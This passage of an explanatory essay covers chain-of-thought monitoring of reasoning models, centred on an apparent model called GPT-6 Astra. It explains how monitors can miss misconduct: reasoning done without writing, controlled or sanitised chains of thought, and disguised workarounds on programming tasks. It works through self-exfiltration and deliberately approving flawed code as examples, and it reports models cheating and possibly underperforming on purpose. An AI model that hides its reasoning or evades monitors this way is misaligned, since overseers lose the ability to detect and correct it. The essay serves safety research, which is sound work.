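The number of loops may also be easy to change. Greenblatt pointed out that Pachocki's statement would be true of a model with a "dial" for the number of loops that is set low for now. Making an ordinary transformer deeper means adding layers and training them, but a developer might be able to make a looped one deeper by running it for more passes, perhaps after a little extra training. Geiping and colleagues' model can be made deeper this way. The post's author sees no reason to worry more about a looped transformer than about an ordinary one of the same depth, but worries more about looped designs overall because their depth may be so easy to increase. Greenblatt asked OpenAI whether more passes would improve Astra's performance, and whether its design would make it natural to increase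 the depth greatly in a future model. If performance levels off after a few passes, developers will have little reason to add more.

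## What each answer means for monitoring reasoning

Developers often use one AI model, called a monitor, to check another model's actions for signs of misconduct. In many systems, the monitor also reads the other model's chain of thought. How much this reveals depends on how much of its reasoning the other model has to write down, and how much it writes when it doesn't have to.

### Necessity and propensity

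Korbak and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and UK AISI, gave two reasons in 2025 to expect misconduct to show up in written reasoning. The first is necessity. They argue that on hard tasks a model can't avoid writing its reasoning down:

1. The most severe harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably take a lot of planning.
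2. Planning requires somewhere to keep intermediate results.
3. In a transformer, a long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the written text, because results from late layers have no other way back to early ones.
4. Models learn language from human writing, so they tend to use words in their ordinary meanings when they reason.

If all four hold, a person or another model can read the plan, but each could fail. Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. Models that can do more in a single pass need to write out less of their reasoning. Further reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from ordinary language, because it rewards right answers and not readable working. The text may also leave out the model's motive, even if it contains all the working a task needs.

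The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Dhoot's hint experiments showed this habit in recent models, and Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. They say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. The difference matters because a habit can change. A developer could weaken it by penalising long reasoning, and a model might drop it if it learns that someone is reading its reasoning.

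### What an innocent chain of thought proves

Suspicious text is a reason to investigate, even if the model didn't need to write it. But the absence of such text is strong evidence of good behaviour only if the model could not have misbehaved without writing something incriminating.

Suppose 1 in 100 runs of a task involves misconduct. If the misconduct requires written reasoning, a monitor might catch 95% of it. About 1 in 2,000 of the runs it passes would then involve misconduct (ignoring false alarms). If the model can misbehave without writing about it, and the monitor catches only 30%, that share would be about 1 in 140, not much better than the 1 in 100 with no monitor.

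If models rely mainly on written steps for hard tasks, finding no planning in the text is good evidence that the model wasn't planning anything complicated. If a single pass is enough for most tasks, monitoring depends on the model's habit of writing down reasoning it could do without writing. Monitoring would still catch some misconduct, but Korbak and colleagues warn that finding none would not be strong evidence of safety by itself.

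The evidence on no-CoT ability better fits a third possibility, in which models need written steps only above some level of difficulty, and that level rises with each generation. It has risen faster than expected. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that Astra probably reached about 30 minutes in September 2026. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A safety argument that relies on models needing written steps therefore has to be checked again for every new model.

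It also needs a wide margin, because a time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. On the curve that researchers fit to estimate horizons, a model with a horizon of 30 minutes and a slope of $s = 1$ would still succeed on a tenth of the tasks that take people four and a half hours, which may be too often for a harmful act.

### A long plan and a quick choice

Suppose an AI agent working inside a company tries to copy its own weights to an outside server without anyone noticing. It has to find the files, gain access and get around any checks it meets, and most of these steps depend on how the earlier ones turned out. The necessity argument works best for tasks like this.

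But the agent doesn't have to do all of it in one pass. Each command it runs and each result it gets back becomes new input to the first layer, just as a written step does. If each decision is easy enough for a single pass, the agent can carry out the plan through a sequence of commands even when its chain of thought is nearly empty. The monitor then has to find the plan in the commands, and a long plan involves many commands for it to examine.

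Suppose a model is reviewing a program, notices a serious security flaw and approves the program anyway. The harmful part is a single decision, and noticing the flaw may not take written steps either, since Astra did especially well at spotting sabotage in long records without them. The chain of thought could contain an innocent reason for the approval, or no reason. The approval itself reveals little about intent, because a deliberate omission looks the same as an honest mistake. A developer would be more likely to catch a deliberate omission by comparing many reviews to see whether the model misses flaws that it reliably finds elsewhere.

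| What the model can do without written steps | A long harmful plan | A quick harmful choice |
|---|---|---|
| Little | The working has to appear in the text | The text may reveal it, but only out of habit |
| Most things | The text may omit it, but the actions may reveal it | Neither the text nor a single action may reveal it |
| Anything below a rising level of difficulty | The text has to contain the working for the hardest parts, until a later model can do those in one pass | Probably below that level already |

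### How researchers measure monitorability

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In the Astra system card, OpenAI describes how it measures this, using tests that Guan and colleagues developed in 2025. A model does a task, and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. The tests are of three kinds:

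- Intervention tests change something in the task, for instance by adding a hint. The monitor has to determine whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that only certain theorems can solve. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask about some measurable feature of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

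The score, called g-mean², is the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is simply their product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases it passes. The monitor's score is the product of the two. A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. One that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25, and one with a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.95 scores 0.76.

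A monitor with the two rates reversed would also score 0.76, but it would be much less practical where misconduct is rare. In a million runs with 100 cases of misconduct, the first monitor catches 80 and raises about 50,000 false alarms, while the second catches 95 and raises about 200,000. Whether that many is tolerable depends on how much trouble each alarm causes. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the developer can easily have the model try again. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using such measurements to decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs.

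OpenAI gave some monitors only the task and the chain of thought, some only the task and the model's actions and outputs, and others everything. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions and outputs. Scores also generally rose as models reasoned for longer, presumably because they had more opportunities to mention what the monitor was looking for. This fits both reasons for expecting misconduct to appear in the text, since the model may write the extra reasoning because it needs to or out of habit.

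### Astra's results

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed for longer chains. OpenAI attributes most of the overall gap to Astra's shorter chains, which often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed and were more often empty or nearly empty. When both models ran at medium effort, as a user might run them, Astra scored lower on almost every monitoring test.

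Chain length doesn't fully explain why Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. On one set of health questions and a test of destructive actions, the difference remained even when Astra's chains were as long as Sol's. OpenAI's change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, much like that of the models that used hints without mentioning them. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code organisation. This wording made Astra harder to monitor, though OpenAI doesn't regard it as proof of deliberate concealment.

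Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of the difference was a real improvement, because on two tests Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. Other parts came from quirks of the tests. Monitors with access to everything still did worse on Astra than on Sol overall.

Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to, and OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch the model deliberately underperforming on a test. But when OpenAI had Astra covertly solve maths problems that take it at least 1,000 tokens, a monitor with access to everything always detected this, as the necessity argument predicts. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning.

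Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Astra is hard to monitor* that this conclusion goes too far. Someone plotting a revolution could use a notebook that the secret police will read, by writing down train times but not what they are for. In the same way, a model may need written steps for a harmful task without needing any step that looks harmful. The maths test doesn't settle this, because any unrelated maths in the text revealed what the model was doing. A plan to sabotage a program could consist mostly of reasoning that also belongs in honest work on that program. The objection seems right. If a model needs written steps to do a task, those steps will appear in the text, but a monitor may not recognise them as misconduct.

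### Control over the chain of thought

A model that can control its chain of thought could keep incriminating material out of it. Researchers measure this ability, called CoT controllability, by giving the model a problem along with an instruction about its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. They then count how often the model follows the instruction.

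In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. The leading models followed instructions about controlling their chains of thought between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote that they were failing to comply but continued to fail. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined when models reasoned for longer, and one 7-billion-parameter model lost more than nine-tenths of its control during reinforcement learning on maths. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time, but said it didn't know why compliance was low or whether it would stay low.

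Six months later they had risen sharply. The table compares OpenAI's results for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens with results from a separate UK AISI test. Both sets of results are in the Astra system card.

| Model | OpenAI's test | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 93% |

The comparison with Sol is fairer than one with the March figures, which weren't limited to chains of a particular length. Astra writes shorter chains, which are easier to control, so the difference in ordinary use is probably larger than the table shows.

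In one of OpenAI's examples, the model had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. GPT-5.5 and Sol both wrote about the instruction and then named a candidate. Astra described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly. The question only requires recalling a fact, which a model can often do in a single pass, so Astra probably had no reasoning to hide in the description. Examples like this involve both controlling the reasoning text and answering without it, and a model that doesn't need the text can control it much more easily.

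Following a user's instruction is also different from concealing something for the model's own ends. OpenAI presents the test as an early warning, not as a measure of how often models hide their reasoning.

### The UK institute's findings

Before Astra's release, UK AISI also assessed how readable its reasoning was. Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier OpenAI models, with more unclear phrases, but its reasoning was generally understandable. Outsiders usually see only a summary of the reasoning, and in UK AISI's longest simulated cybersecurity runs, as many as 80% of the summaries were missing. The institute had little time, didn't test whether Astra could evade monitors in practice, and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

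UK AISI had been expecting AI systems to become harder to monitor. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with experts to describe how AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening in the models the institute tested before release, "some faster than we anticipated". UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the results as a reason to treat oversight as more important, since developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

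凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that Astra, without written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas no model UK AISI had previously tested could manage problems longer than about 6 minutes. The 40-minute figure is somewhat higher than the 30.9 minutes from the institute's tests before release. It also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. In simulated tests, they more often got past monitors that read only their actions, though monitors caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

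UK AISI explicitly instructed models to leave things out of their reasoning in its tests, so it doesn't say how often they do this in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Why monitorability is falling

OpenAI's staff mainly blame rising capability rather than architecture. The company says it is fairly confident that it did not grade Astra's reasoning directly in any significant part of training. It also found that controllability rose along with the ability to answer without written reasoning.

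Mowshowitz accepts that capability explains much of the decline but thinks something else contributed. Based on Astra's general ability, he would have expected a no-CoT horizon of 5 to 9 minutes on maths, not 30. He also points out that Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's March study found that such training reduced it. The causes he suspects include recurrent depth and the growing amount of text about chain-of-thought monitoring in training data.

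Neither of his arguments is decisive. The expected horizon is his own extrapolation, and memorised problems may have inflated the measured horizon. The March result on reinforcement learning came from a small model trained only on maths, so Astra's much broader training could have had the opposite effect without anyone grading its reasoning. But given the reversal, OpenAI can't assume that more reinforcement learning will keep controllability low, and it says it is still investigating the cause.

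Rising capability seems too simple an explanation for Astra's decline, because OpenAI's November study linked no-CoT ability to perplexity and architecture. OpenAI also reports in that study that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase controllability. Capability, training and architecture aren't really rival explanations, since a change of architecture can make a model more capable, which can make its written reasoning less necessary. To measure how much each contributed to the decline, OpenAI would have to compare versions of the model that differ in only one of them.

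If a change in training or architecture makes a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring, developers could undo the change, though performance might suffer. If the reasoning becomes less useful because the model predicts text better, they would have to give up some of the progress they are working towards or find other ways to monitor the model.

### Limits on depth and on training

A limit on opaque serial depth would keep written reasoning necessary for the longest calculations. It would rule out designs that take thousands of unreadable steps, and a developer could check compliance from the design alone, before training. Korbak and colleagues make the milder recommendation that developers weigh the loss of readable reasoning before adopting a new architecture and explain their decision when they release the model.

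But a limit on depth wouldn't have prevented most of the recent decline. If Pachocki is right that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, models have become far better at answering without written reasoning while their depth has at most doubled. Through training, they have learned to use that depth better. A limit low enough to stop this would probably be lower than the depth of models already in use.

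Another proposal is to avoid training the reasoning text to look good. If training rewards a model for harmless-looking reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the harmful parts without changing what it does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises AI developers to prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", all else being equal. OpenAI has committed to something similar.

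Avoiding direct pressure on the reasoning asks less of developers than giving up an architecture, but they can't follow the practice perfectly. Korbak and colleagues describe several indirect pressures. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please people may also change the reasoning. Users who see the chain of thought may complain about it, which could push the developer to clean it up. Korbak and colleagues also don't want an absolute rule, since supervising the reasoning might sometimes make a model behave much better while making it only slightly harder to monitor. And if OpenAI is right that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, then avoiding such pressure wasn't enough to keep controllability low.

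### Training for informative reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose adding a stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about what it does next. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for chain $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\ln\frac{p_i}{\bar{p}_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the chain's output after reading that chain, $\bar{p}_i$ is the average probability it gives to the same output after each of the chains, and $T_i$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after three others. The average is 0.25, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after all four chains, the reward is zero. That is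 what happens when a model has settled on its answer from the prompt and writes reasoning that makes no difference.

The training concentrates on the less informative chains. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain, which discourages it from giving words a private meaning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), a summary of the work, points out that the method needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor looks for.

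They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, which made it less monitorable, as judged by another language model. Their method then recovered part of the loss while keeping most of the savings in length:

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Savings in length kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% |

They also used a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to conceal its cheating on programming tasks. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead, until the chains were about as long as those from the new training, raised detection only to 3.9%, so the new training must have changed the content of the reasoning and not just its length.

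The results are promising, but the paper's abstract overstates them by saying that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability. In the AIME run above, it recovered less than a quarter, and the monitor still missed more than three-fifths of the cheating. The reward also measures only how well the text predicts the output, so a chain of thought could score well if it correctly predicted a harmful action but gave a false reason for it.

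The method strengthens propensity but doesn't change necessity. A model that can do a task in one pass still can after this training, so it could stop writing informative reasoning in situations the training didn't cover. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't manipulate its reasoning in this way. For now, the method is probably most useful for repairing damage that a developer knows it has caused, for example by penalising long chains of reasoning.

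### Reading more than the text

If written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on other evidence, most obviously the model's actions. A model can't delete a database or send money without doing something observable. OpenAI expects that monitors could recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing any reasoning. It now monitors all of Astra's tool use, inside the company and among customers, with a system that analyses reasoning and actions together. Actions are much weaker evidence of a quick harmful choice, or of deliberately poor work on safety research, where the question is why the model did something.

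Monitoring internal activations could help with such cases. Probes can sometimes detect a model's likely answer before it appears in the text, so they might detect other hidden states too. Anwar and colleagues found that their training also made unsafe behaviour easier for probes to predict. But a probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect, whereas someone reading a chain of thought may notice something nobody expected. OpenAI says it is still investigating activation monitoring, and Mowshowitz thinks no promising replacement for reading the reasoning exists yet.

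Outsiders can judge how urgent this is only if developers publish their measurements. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report monitorability when they release a model, and OpenAI did so for Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki co-wrote that request. Greenblatt, one of Astra's strongest critics, was also a co-author. draganover wants all the leading developers to publish, as OpenAI has, how their base models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, so that others can see how quickly written reasoning is becoming optional.

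OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It hasn't said what the limit is. Mowshowitz argues that the industry may need binding rules, because a company that believes its rivals have given up on readable reasoning has little reason to protect its own.
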